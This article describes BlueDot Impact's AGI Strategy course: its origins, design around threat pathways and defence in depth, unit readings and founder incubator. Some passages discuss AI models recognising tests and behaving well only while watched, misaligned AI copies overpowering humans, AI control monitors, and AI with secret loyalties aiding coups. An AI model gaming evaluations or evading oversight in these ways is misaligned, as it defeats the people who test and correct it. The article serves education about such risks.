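# BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy Course as an Entry Point to AI Safety

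## What the course is, and what BlueDot taught before it (2021 to early 2025)

AGI Strategy is a free online course for people new to working on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence through technical research, policy and societal preparedness. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI and biosecurity, launched it in 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Participants study what is driving companies and governments towards AGI, how it could lead to catastrophe, what might prevent that, and where they could help.

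The course takes 25 hours. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* page lists two timetables with the same content, one of five hours a day for five days and the other of five hours a week for five weeks. Each of the five units consists of three hours of reading and writing alone and a two-hour video call with about eight people. A facilitator, who BlueDot promises will be an AI safety expert, leads the discussion. This format, in which a small group goes through the material together on a shared timetable, is called a cohort-based course. The calls have no fixed hour. Applicants give their availability, and BlueDot tries to match them with a group.

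BlueDot aims the course at people with skills in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect them to AI safety. The course is also for people already heading for jobs in technical safety or AI governance (the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI) who want the wider picture first. BlueDot welcomes ambitious newcomers too, and says the course is for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard".

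Most of this format is older than the course.

### From a reading group to AI Safety Fundamentals

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In 2020, people who wanted to learn about it were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work, or to get a researcher on a call. The forum had no clear order, and beginners could not tell a founding paper from a half-formed idea. Researchers had time for only so many calls, and calls favoured people confident enough to ask strangers basic questions. At a reading group in Cambridge, newcomers could not follow the paper and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts.

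Dewi Erwan, an organiser in Cambridge, and Richard Ngo, a researcher who was then a doctoral student there, responded with a syllabus. Ngo assembled most of it by putting existing papers and posts in a sensible order, which takes much less work than writing a course from scratch. A small trial ran in early 2021, and a larger online round ran that summer. Erwan had expected about 50 applications and got roughly 250. The organisers accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. Each week for seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and then met in groups of about five for an hour and a half. They could then spend four more weeks on a project. About 71% of participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions.

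This course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and later AI Safety Fundamentals. Its syllabus was technical. The early weeks covered what AGI might be and how a system could acquire goals that nobody intended, the middle weeks covered training methods that might prevent this, and the last taught week covered governance.

The organisers ran the course as part of Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in the movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, before founding a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact, in 2022 to concentrate on courses. The alignment course that BlueDot advertised for February 2023 kept the Cambridge format of eight weeks of reading and discussion, at around four hours a week, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot most wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects, though it expected between a quarter and half of the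 participants to come from other backgrounds. According to the timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it added governance and biosecurity courses in 2023. The AI courses kept the AI Safety Fundamentals name and their own website until BlueDot moved everything to one web address, a change it explained in BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation*.

At the start, some researchers doubted that a course was needed, since serious people could work through the sources alone, as many in the field had. The objection has some merit, because a person willing to spend months on unsorted posts may well make a good researcher. But relying on self-study also excludes capable people who don't have months to spare, and mid-career civil servants are more likely to be in that position than students.

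It is harder to establish whether the courses moved people into the field. The best early figure is in BlueDot Impact's *Case for Support*, a fundraising document from June 2024. Of the people who took the January 2022 alignment course, 18 (5%) were working on AI safety when they began, and two years later 123 (37%) held what BlueDot counts as impactful AI safety roles. This is a before-and-after count with no comparison group. The participants had applied because they were already interested, so some of them would surely have made the move anyway, though no one knows how many.

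### Why BlueDot wanted a shorter way in

By 2024 the alignment and governance courses had each grown to about 13 weeks, with four weeks of icebreakers and introductory AI content, four of core material, and five for a project. Adam Jones, then BlueDot's specialist in technical AI safety, listed the problems with this format in BlueDot's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, which he published on 16 September 2024.

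The two courses shared almost two thirds of their structure, so people who took both repeated much of the material, and some had complained. Applicants could wait up to three months for the next round and might lose interest while they waited. Only about half of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied. Long courses also left more time for other commitments to interfere. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session of that round and that half completed a project. Staff also repeated work. While sketching a new course on AI regulation, Jones noticed that he was designing the same introductory sessions again.

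Jones proposed turning the introduction into a separate course, with the working title "Introduction to transformative AI". Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. He imagined five self-paced sessions that anyone could start on any day, without an application or a facilitator. Software or other students would mark the assignments. The alignment and governance courses would then be shorter, because everyone would already know the basics.

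The weak point was the lack of group discussion. Large self-paced courses typically lose most of the people who enrol, and weekly group meetings were much of the reason the Cambridge model had worked. Jones recognised the problem but left it as an open question. He wrote that if BlueDot used facilitators, it would have to bring back some kind of application process because too many people would want to join.

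### Intro to Transformative AI

BlueDot chose a facilitated course. On 22 November 2024 it opened applications for a free five-day course that would run from 2 to 6 December, with three hours a day and discussions in small groups. *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* lists 20 places. The course was short, as Jones had planned, but BlueDot dropped the part of his plan meant to reach ten times as many students. It later released a self-paced course open to everyone, the two-hour Future of AI. BlueDot was still offering the five-day course in 2025, when its listing for *Intro to Transformative AI* had rolling applications and 20 places per course.

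BlueDot described the audience broadly as people who want to "rapidly develop their understanding" of transformative AI and its effect on humanity. By the end of the week, according to BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* page, they would have the knowledge and contacts to take a first step towards contributing. BlueDot stated no technical requirement, and the first unit assumes no prior knowledge.

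The core readings across the five units take seven hours by BlueDot's timings, which leaves about eight of the course's fifteen hours for exercises and discussion. The surviving reading lists differ from what the December 2024 group read. BlueDot must have revised them after that first run, because at least one core item, the essay *Prophecies of the Flood*, dates from January 2025.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* covers how AI systems work and has the longest reading time, at an hour and fifty minutes. Two of the four core items introduce large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Another explains how AI learns, and the last is a paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, and on what it means for national security. The level is roughly that of Jones's proposal, in which a student should be able to define a parameter, explain in outline how training adjusts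 a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and say why computing power matters so much.

The second unit turns to what people are building and why. The core list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* takes an hour and twenty minutes:

- *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*
- *Why are people building AI systems?*
- *How Fast is AI Improving?*
- *Beyond Chat: AI Agent Demo*
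- *From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs*
- *Prophecies of the Flood*

The first of these, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, defines three degrees of change. Narrowly transformative AI alters one domain, such as the military. Transformative AI changes society broadly, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI brings a shift comparable to the industrial revolution. People in the field commonly use "transformative AI" to mean something closer to the paper's "radically transformative", which can confuse beginners. The essay on "OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) adds up the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and extends the trend until it reaches AGI.

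Four more readings are optional, including *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Making that one optional seems like a mistake, because a participant short of time would read the extrapolation to AGI and miss the counter-argument unless a facilitator brought it up.

Jones had planned to teach risks before benefits, but BlueDot reversed the order. *Unit 3* presents the hopeful case. Two of its core readings are essays by the heads of AI companies, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and *Moore's Law for Everything* by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The unit also introduces the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does AI research. *Unit 4* covers the risks. Its core readings include an essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning and *What failure looks like*, which was on Ngo's 2021 syllabus.

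The last unit changed most between the proposal and the course. Jones had wanted a session on what AI safety is, with a map of its main areas, followed by advice on next steps. The core reading list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* is nearly all careers material: profiles of technical and governance work, a guide to alignment careers, and a job board. Intro to Transformative AI had no unit on what could be done about the risks, so participants went almost directly from four readings on how things might go wrong to job profiles.

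The rest of the modular plan seems to have stalled. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, the reading list for the first unit of the governance course, includes all four core readings from unit 1 of Intro to Transformative AI. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, the list for the second unit, repeats several from the middle of that course. The lists are undated, so BlueDot may have trimmed them at some point, but on this evidence it added a short course alongside the long ones without removing the duplicate readings.

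### How it relates to AGI Strategy

The two courses are superficially similar. Both are free and online, have five units and live discussion, and can fit into a working week. The table compares the older course with AGI Strategy as it stood in early 2026, before BlueDot rewrote it.

| | Intro to Transformative AI | AGI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| Timetable | 5 days | 5 days or 5 weeks |
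| Size | 20 places per run | Many groups of about 8 |
| Audience | People who want a fast grounding | People ready to act, including experienced professionals |
| First question | How do AI systems work? | How could the race to AGI lead somewhere better? |
| Treatment of risk | One unit, after one on benefits | One unit on mapping and ranking threats |
| Treatment of solutions | Mostly career guides | A full unit on layers of defence |

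The last row matters most. In the early 2026 outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the fourth unit covers defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause disaster. Intro to Transformative AI left out this step, but it had a unit on how a language model works. AGI Strategy had no such unit and opened with competition between companies and states.

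Intro to Transformative AI and AGI Strategy both cover the intelligence explosion. Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, was an optional reading in the older course and became one of the threats that AGI Strategy participants could choose to study. None of the three core items on steering the race in *Unit 1* of AGI Strategy appears in the older course.

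The AGI Strategy timetable more closely resembles that of a course for economists that BlueDot offered in February 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI* page describes five weeks of about five hours each, with two to three hours of study and a two-hour discussion, plus a separate five-day version. Apart from the four-week project at the end, this format is nearly the same as AGI Strategy's. By then BlueDot regularly ran five-day courses, including one on governance, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*.

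AGI Strategy seems to have replaced Intro to Transformative AI as BlueDot's facilitated introductory course, though BlueDot does not appear to have said so anywhere. In July 2026, BlueDot's course list omitted the older course and recommended starting with AGI Strategy before taking others. BlueDot's 2026 advice for groups that want to run its material themselves lists four current courses, and Intro to Transformative AI is not one of them. The older course's page was still online in May 2026, inviting applications for 20 places, but it looks like a page left up after the course stopped running.

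BlueDot may not have planned AGI Strategy as an entry point. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, which presented its new line-up in 2025, listed the two-hour Future of AI as the starter course. AGI Strategy was one level up, beside the governance and technical courses, and BlueDot meant it for "leaders and entrepreneurs".

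## How the course was designed and launched in 2025

BlueDot Impact traces its new course line-up to OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024. This reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored far above earlier systems on tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning. BlueDot's staff reviewed their courses and concluded that the courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

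OpenAI's announcement of o3 can't be the whole explanation. Jones had already proposed breaking up the courses in September 2024 because they were long and repetitive. BlueDot Impact's planning notes show that staff were comparing ways to write a general AI safety strategy by 13 December, a week before the announcement. The model probably made existing work more urgent. It may also have made it more ambitious, since Jones had mainly wanted to teach the same material more efficiently, and BlueDot was now asking what the whole field needed.

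### Building a plan from threats

The staff had read other people's AI safety plans and still didn't know how to start their own. In the notes they listed eight possible methods. One was to work up from individual risks, taking them from an MIT database, starting with the most pressing, and writing scenarios for each. The scenarios would vary in how soon transformative AI arrived, how fast it improved, how hard alignment was, and who built it.

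They would then break each risk into a chain of steps, which the course would later call a threat pathway. Their example was bioterrorism:

1. A radicalised person has access to an AI system that is able and willing to help.
2. The person uses it to plan an attack.
3. The person gathers materials and develops a weapon.
4. The person releases it.
5. A pandemic grows and kills many people.

For each step, staff would look for something that could stop the chain or at least make the next step less likely. For example, a developer might train the model to refuse at step 2, and suppliers of synthetic DNA might screen orders at step 3. After doing this for every risk, staff would pool the measures and pick the smallest set that significantly reduced all the risks.

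This is a sensible way to find measures that serve several purposes at once, but it takes a great deal of work. Even three settings for each of the four variables would produce 81 scenarios per risk. BlueDot rated the method high for being easy to start and low for avoiding what staff called a tar pit. Starting from broad categories such as misuse and misalignment scored higher for producing a sufficient plan but lower for being easy to start. Another option was to study which jobs career advisers already recommended and work out why. Staff expected this to produce a practical plan, but not a sufficient one.

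BlueDot used the chain of steps for longer than the scoring exercise. It made threat mapping part of the course and also used the method with people who wanted to start organisations.

### What the experts disagreed about

BlueDot also interviewed more than 50 people working in AI safety. As BlueDot Impact describes them, the conversations covered five questions:

- How soon will AI be capable enough to pose major risks?
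- How costly will it be to keep these systems under control?
- How quickly will the most advanced capabilities spread to bad actors?
- Will AI make it easier to attack society or to defend it?
- How much evidence will governments need before they act?

Different answers lead to different plans. If dangerous capabilities reach small groups within months of appearing at the leading companies, restricting who can train the largest models gains little time, and money might do more good if spent on vaccines and secure software. But if AI helps attackers more than defenders, these defenses may never catch up, and restrictions look necessary again. If governments act only after a visible disaster, the restrictions may come too late.

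The experts' proposals ranged from central government control over the training and use of AI to fully decentralised training alongside a more resilient society. People who were particularly worried about bad actors favoured central control, while those who mainly feared concentrated power favoured decentralisation. Compromise is hard because letting a state decide who may train AI concentrates power, while decentralised training could put powerful systems within reach of bad actors.

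*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier set of 17 expert interviews, also found the field more divided than an outsider might expect. Many of the experts thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. When BlueDot announced its new courses, it gave the range of opinion but not the number of people who held each view, so readers can't tell how common the extreme views were.

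### Five layers of defence

BlueDot Impact sorted most AI safety work into five layers, following the principle of defence in depth. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle when they give a reactor a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safe control rods.

| Layer | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe or hostile groups from building unacceptably dangerous AI | Controls on the computing power that training requires |
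| Detect | Find out what a system can do before it causes harm | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Constrain | Keep a system under control even if it has dangerous capabilities | Defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions |
| Withstand | Make society more resilient to attacks that use AI | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Adapt | Manage social change and spread prosperity | Economic policy reform |

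BlueDot Impact later reduced the five to three for teaching. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, also uses a defence-in-depth model.

The framework suited BlueDot, which had just heard 50 experts disagree, because nearly everyone's preferred policy fits somewhere in the table. BlueDot argued that people should stop debating whether these layers are needed and instead debate "how thick each one should be". That is fair, but much of the disagreement between the two camps was about how thick the first layer should be.

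### Do the layers add up?

The argument for layering safeguards is that their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. With hypothetical failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, all three layers would fail together 0.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006), compared with 10% for the best layer alone.

If an invented shared cause defeats all three layers 5% of the time, and the original failure rates hold for the other 95%, the combined failure rate becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.006) = 0.0557, or about 5.6%. This is more than nine times the original 0.6%. Extra layers would then barely help. A fourth layer that failed 10% of the time, and that the same cause could also defeat, would only lower the total to about 5.1%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it to about 3.1%.

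Detection and constraint could both fail because of a single ability. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends, evaluators will underestimate the model, and its developer may then choose controls that are too weak.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. It looks at how much the techniques' failure modes overlap. If every technique had exactly the same failure modes, using several would provide no more protection than using one.

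An intelligent opponent, such as a hostile state or a very capable AI system, could probe each layer and plan a route through all the gaps. Ten consumer firewalls are not much better than one against a government hacker who knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. Critics of defence in depth conclude that it can be better to put scarce money and people into one safeguard that is very hard to break. They also point out that layers interact and that a complicated system is harder to check for mistakes.

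One reply is that nobody has the one strong safeguard. Even a careful argument that a system is safe could contain a mistake its reviewers missed. A weak layer may still slow an attacker or raise the alarm, and multiplying failure rates leaves out that benefit. In the invented example, the three layers together still fail less often than the best one alone, which would fail 14.5% of the time with the shared cause included.

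BlueDot's layers also have an advantage over a stack of alignment techniques, because they work in different ways. A respirator protects its wearer however the attacker got past a model's restrictions. But prevention and detection look more likely to fail together, because both depend heavily on governments and companies being willing to act. There is a good case for building several layers, but their combined strength depends on how likely they are to fail together, and BlueDot called them independent without testing whether they are.

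### The planned courses

BlueDot Impact thought each layer needed dozens of specialisms. For example, prevention would need treaty negotiators and chip security experts, and adaptation would need economists and philosophers. BlueDot therefore planned a three-level portfolio of courses and hoped to hire specialists to design and run them.

The starter level was Future of AI, a two-hour course. *The Future of AI Course* describes interactive demonstrations of how current systems work, followed by material on why very powerful AI could arrive this decade, what that might mean for people's work and daily lives, and how they could help shape it.

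The foundational level had four parallel tracks:

- AGI Strategy, for "leaders and entrepreneurs"
- AI Governance, for policymakers
- Technical AI Safety, for machine learning engineers
- Defensive Engineering, for people building resilient infrastructure and response systems

Above these would come advanced programmes on particular problems, which BlueDot left open until it had hired the specialists.

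Under this plan, a civil servant could finish Future of AI and go straight to the governance track. AGI Strategy only later became the usual first step before the other facilitated courses. Even then, BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* told people who had not yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to take Future of AI first.

BlueDot Impact built only part of the portfolio. Its 2026 course list includes the strategy, governance and technical courses but not Defensive Engineering. The biosecurity course covers some of the same material, and a 30-hour technical project course is the closest thing on the list to an advanced programme.

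### Launch and the search for founders

BlueDot launched AGI Strategy in about September 2025. The course was still "upcoming" when BlueDot presented the portfolio, and *A BlueDot incubator v1* gives 27 October as the start of the second round. In a later post about recruiting founders, BlueDot wrote that the course had launched "two months ago". That post mentions a $25 billion commitment that the OpenAI Foundation announced on 28 October, so the course probably didn't launch much before the end of August. An application deadline of 19 September fits these dates.

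A $1 million fund accompanied the course. BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and believed the field needed 100,000 by 2030. Existing organisations already could not take everyone who wanted to join, so BlueDot looked for people who might start new ones.

Two months after the launch, BlueDot Impact reported that the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised more than $1 million, and about $50 million in total. BlueDot had invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks" at its office, where staff helped them improve their ideas and start AI safety companies. It had also awarded $130,000 in grants for work on a system for assessing risk in AI insurance and on better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

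The $50 million is evidence that BlueDot could attract experienced entrepreneurs, but it is little evidence about the course, because the founders were attractive recruits due to their fundraising record. The grants are more relevant, although two months is too soon to judge them and BlueDot had spent only 13% of the fund.

BlueDot openly described its first incubator week as improvised. Seven people came to London expecting an in-person version of AGI Strategy, and on the first day staff realised they were running something closer to an incubator. The goal was to find at least one pair of co-founders. Staff saw almost immediately that none of the seven would start anything together, and blamed their own selection process. By Friday the group had written six documents, each describing a problem and a possible solution, on subjects such as data centre security and crisis simulations. There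 was no final pitch day, and the change of plan unsettled some participants.

The week did lead to at least one investment in a new company. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* reported a £50,000 grant to Exona, a start-up that prices the risks of AI models and had since raised more money and begun hiring. Exona is presumably the insurance project, in which case it received about half of the $130,000.

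For the next round, on 17–21 November, BlueDot wanted participants to model a threat step by step on Monday and call leading experts by the end of Tuesday. They would develop their ideas on Wednesday, prepare a pitch on Thursday and ask BlueDot for funding on Friday. The main routes into the round were the AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses. BlueDot had received more than 2,000 applications by then, so a week for a few founders could serve only a tiny share of the people the courses attracted.

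The co-founder problem shaped the later version. According to BlueDot Impact's 2026 listing, *Incubator Week*, applicants bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder to San Francisco for five days, with up to $200,000 in grants available. By then, BlueDot had also opened applications for all its grants to people who had never taken one of its courses.

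## What the course taught in the first half of 2026

Few participants attended an incubator week. Most took only the five units, listed below as BlueDot Impact described them in March 2026. The times are for the work people did alone before each call.

| Unit | Main question | Time alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Racing to a Better Future | What future do we want, and how could the race to AGI lead there? | 2 h 10 min |
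| 2. Drivers of AI Progress | What makes AI better, and could progress speed up? | 2 h 55 min |
| 3. Pathways to Harm | How could AI cause a catastrophe? | 2 h 15 min to 2 h 55 min |
| 4. Defence in Depth | What could prevent one? | 2 h 15 min |
| 5. Start Contributing | What will you do about it? | 2 h 45 min |

Some of the readings were added after the first participants took the course in 2025. One required article came out in November 2025, after the second round had started, and an optional essay by Dario Amodei in January 2026.

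### Unit 1: the race

Before reading about the race to AGI, participants spent 55 minutes imagining a better future and 20 minutes on an exercise about which future they wanted. This order is sensible because it is hard to judge a strategy without knowing its goal.

BlueDot Impact required three readings on steering the race. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote one of them, *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*. She worries that many safety proposals rely on a few trusted authorities controlling the technology, and wants approaches that leave room for experiment and competition. In another, *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, the journalist Sigal Samuel uses Anthropic as the test case. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-minded company, and Samuel argues that investors and competitors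 push even such a company into compromises.

In the remaining reading, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers respond to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence. If one state came close to a decisive lead in AI, rivals would sabotage its AI project, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to win outright.

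The idea is modelled on nuclear deterrence, but the comparison is shaky. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody has agreed what a training run that threatens other states would look like. A government that feared sabotage might also hide its data centres instead of slowing down.

### Unit 2: what drives progress

The main technical reading was CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan, who writes that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." These systems work out their own rules from examples, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on chess knowledge that grandmasters gave it in advance.

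Governments can act on each part of this triad of algorithms, data and computing power by attracting the researchers who write algorithms, regulating data, or restricting chip exports. Chips are probably the easiest to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Buchanan, who later worked on AI in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, that events had confirmed his view that computing power is central. He isn't a neutral judge of his own prediction, but the enormous sums that companies have since spent on data centres support it.

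The paper predates ChatGPT. The course also included Ethan Mollick's *Scaling: The State of Play in AI*, which covers a newer trend of models improving their answers by using more computing power while they work on a problem.

The course then assigned an hour and ten minutes of reading on the intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that might follow once AI does AI research. Whether it would happen depends on what else slows the work down. Suppose a 100-day project is half writing code and half waiting for experiments on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days (5 + 50), which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. For an explosion, AI would have to cut the waiting too, perhaps by picking better experiments.

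Two works from April 2025 represent the two sides of this debate. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. BlueDot's required reading included *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk article by both teams. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly with nanofactories and swarms of satellites that capture the sun's energy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring gradual growth, as earlier technologies did.

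Much of their disagreement is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the essay, separates the invention of a method from the later work of building products and getting people to change how they work. A model can do very well on tests years before a hospital has a product it can rely on. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team denies that advanced AI would spread slowly or that progress has strict speed limits. The reply has some force, because AI companies can use their own systems straight away. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, so Kapoor and Narayanan need some other reason to expect slow progress there, such as the time experiments take.

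By December 2026 the decisive year of the AI 2027 scenario had not begun, but Narayanan's position could already be tested. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, the only source for this here, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are much closer to such an assistant than anything available in early 2025, although a personal assistant has to handle a wider range of work.

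### Which sceptics people had to read

The unit's reading list is fairly balanced. In the part on whether progress will accelerate, all three required readings are about disagreement: the joint article, Toner on unresolved debates, and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, writing for BlueDot, on why people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive.

But BlueDot Impact made the strongest sceptical arguments optional. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, by Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, argues that current systems still lack important abilities and that faster software research alone wouldn't get round a shortage of computing power. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings as well as on the brain or program. He points out that science already uses its own results to improve itself, yet its progress has stayed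 roughly steady while the resources going into it have grown enormously. *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*, whose title is now badly out of date, was also optional.

A participant who did only the required work therefore read long arguments by advocates of rapid change, but encountered the sceptics' views mainly through surveys and an article about what the two sides share. Age can't explain why Chollet's 2017 essay wasn't required, since the required list included Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, from 2015. BlueDot could have improved the unit by replacing Urban's piece with Erdil's, without adding much to the workload.

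### Unit 3: choosing a threat

The required readings for mapping threats, which BlueDot Impact timed at 55 minutes, include *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. In it, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them. Training a human-level system would take so much computing power that its owner could then use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for a year. If those copies shared a goal and worked together, they would be like a hostile country with a very large population. Most of the dispute over the argument is about its assumption that the copies would share a goal.

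*A Playbook for Securing AI*, a participant's account from June 2026, uses a different name for the course but describes the same readings and layers. The participant found it especially useful to distinguish, as Richard Ngo does, between misalignment and misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI, but noticed that the two could look identical from the outside.

Participants then spent 35 minutes ranking threats and chose one of four for closer study.

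**Power concentration.** The key reading was *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. A traditional coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or leak the plan. AI could remove that check by doing their jobs. A head of state could replace staff with systems that obey one person instead of the law, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into software that an army later buys. A small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the full argument depends on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. Replacing only some of them could still help a plotter, who would need fewer accomplices.

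Everyone on the course had already read about AI-enabled coups when they mapped threats. The only new item in BlueDot Impact's list for this option was a summary of AI 2027.

**Gradual disempowerment.** In this scenario, people lose influence without anyone seizing power. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* opens in an imagined 2040 in which people have plenty of money and entertainment but no jobs and no real influence. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explains how incentives could lead there. Companies automate junior jobs first, then more senior ones. Capital and control of AI come to matter much more than labour, and states and companies lose their reason to care about ordinary people.

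One objection is that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the industrial revolution, and that this can be good for everyone else. But aristocrats kept property and legal rights in a society that other people ran, and it isn't obvious that humans would keep theirs if AI ran everything.

Jason Collins discussed this topic on the course and then took it further in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026). He had long argued for giving more decisions to machines, because statistical predictions often beat human judgement. He now also worries that competition could remove people from decisions entirely. BlueDot strongly influenced the option's reading list, since its staff wrote the summary and Drago had been its governance specialist.

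**Catastrophic pandemics.** AI could help someone design or produce a dangerous pathogen. The required introduction, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, treats the size of the danger as an open question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange discussed a later experiment in which scientists made viruses designed by Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Many of the viruses were viable, but they infect bacteria, not people. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and a way to spread a pathogen. However, NTI, a security non-profit, reported in its spring 2026 review that AI coding tools had lowered the barriers to computational biology.

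The readings on **critical infrastructure collapse** cover cyberattacks on power grids and other essential services, which often depend on one another. A long power cut can stop water pumps and use up the fuel for a hospital's backup generators. The five items BlueDot Impact listed include a 2024 benchmark of AI hacking skills, and this part of the material has aged fastest. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) says that by May 2026, AI systems had found thousands of vulnerabilities in infrastructure thought to be secure, and companies were withholding their best models from the public. Mahmood writes for an advocacy group that wants a stronger national security policy. Defenders can use the same discoveries to repair software, but utilities that rarely update their systems will benefit slowly.

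### Unit 4: three layers against a coup

BlueDot kept three layers for teaching: prevent dangerous training, constrain dangerous capabilities and withstand dangerous actions. They suit the bioterrorism example in BlueDot's planning notes because each layer can interrupt the chain of events at a different step.

Power concentration is harder. Someone who chose it in unit 3 might have written this pathway:

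1. A company or government project gets far ahead in AI.
2. A few leaders gain sole control of its strongest systems.
3. They use AI for work that would otherwise need the consent of soldiers and officials.
4. They take control of the state.
5. AI surveillance and policing make it very hard to remove them.

The two required readings on BlueDot Impact's prevention list support nearly opposite approaches. One is an open letter calling for an international treaty. As *A Playbook for Securing AI* describes it, the treaty would set global limits on the computing power used for training, create a shared safety laboratory, and set up a commission to check compliance. If the limits worked, they could stop anyone from getting far ahead at step 1. The other reading is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take over the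 race to superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, private companies still build the leading models. Aschenbrenner thinks a government with checks and balances is safer than a private company, but for this threat, a single national project is close to steps 1 and 2 of the pathway.

Constraint fits worst as a defence against a coup by an AI developer's own leaders. The course's required readings covered alignment, AI control and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Control means limiting the damage that a system could do even if it were misaligned. For example, a developer can have a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's work, or require human approval for important actions. Alignment and control protect the developer from the AI. But if the developer's leaders are planning a coup, a perfectly aligned system would help them, and they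 would be in charge of the monitoring. Protecting the weights stops outside thieves but also helps insiders keep the model to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues suggest safeguards that would work at this point. Companies could train models to refuse to help anyone, including their own executives, seize power illegally. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the strongest systems. A participant would have had to recall these safeguards from unit 3.

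The only required reading on withstanding attacks was *d/acc: one year later*, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published in January 2025. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtration and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He also describes an emergency measure to prevent dangerous training, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

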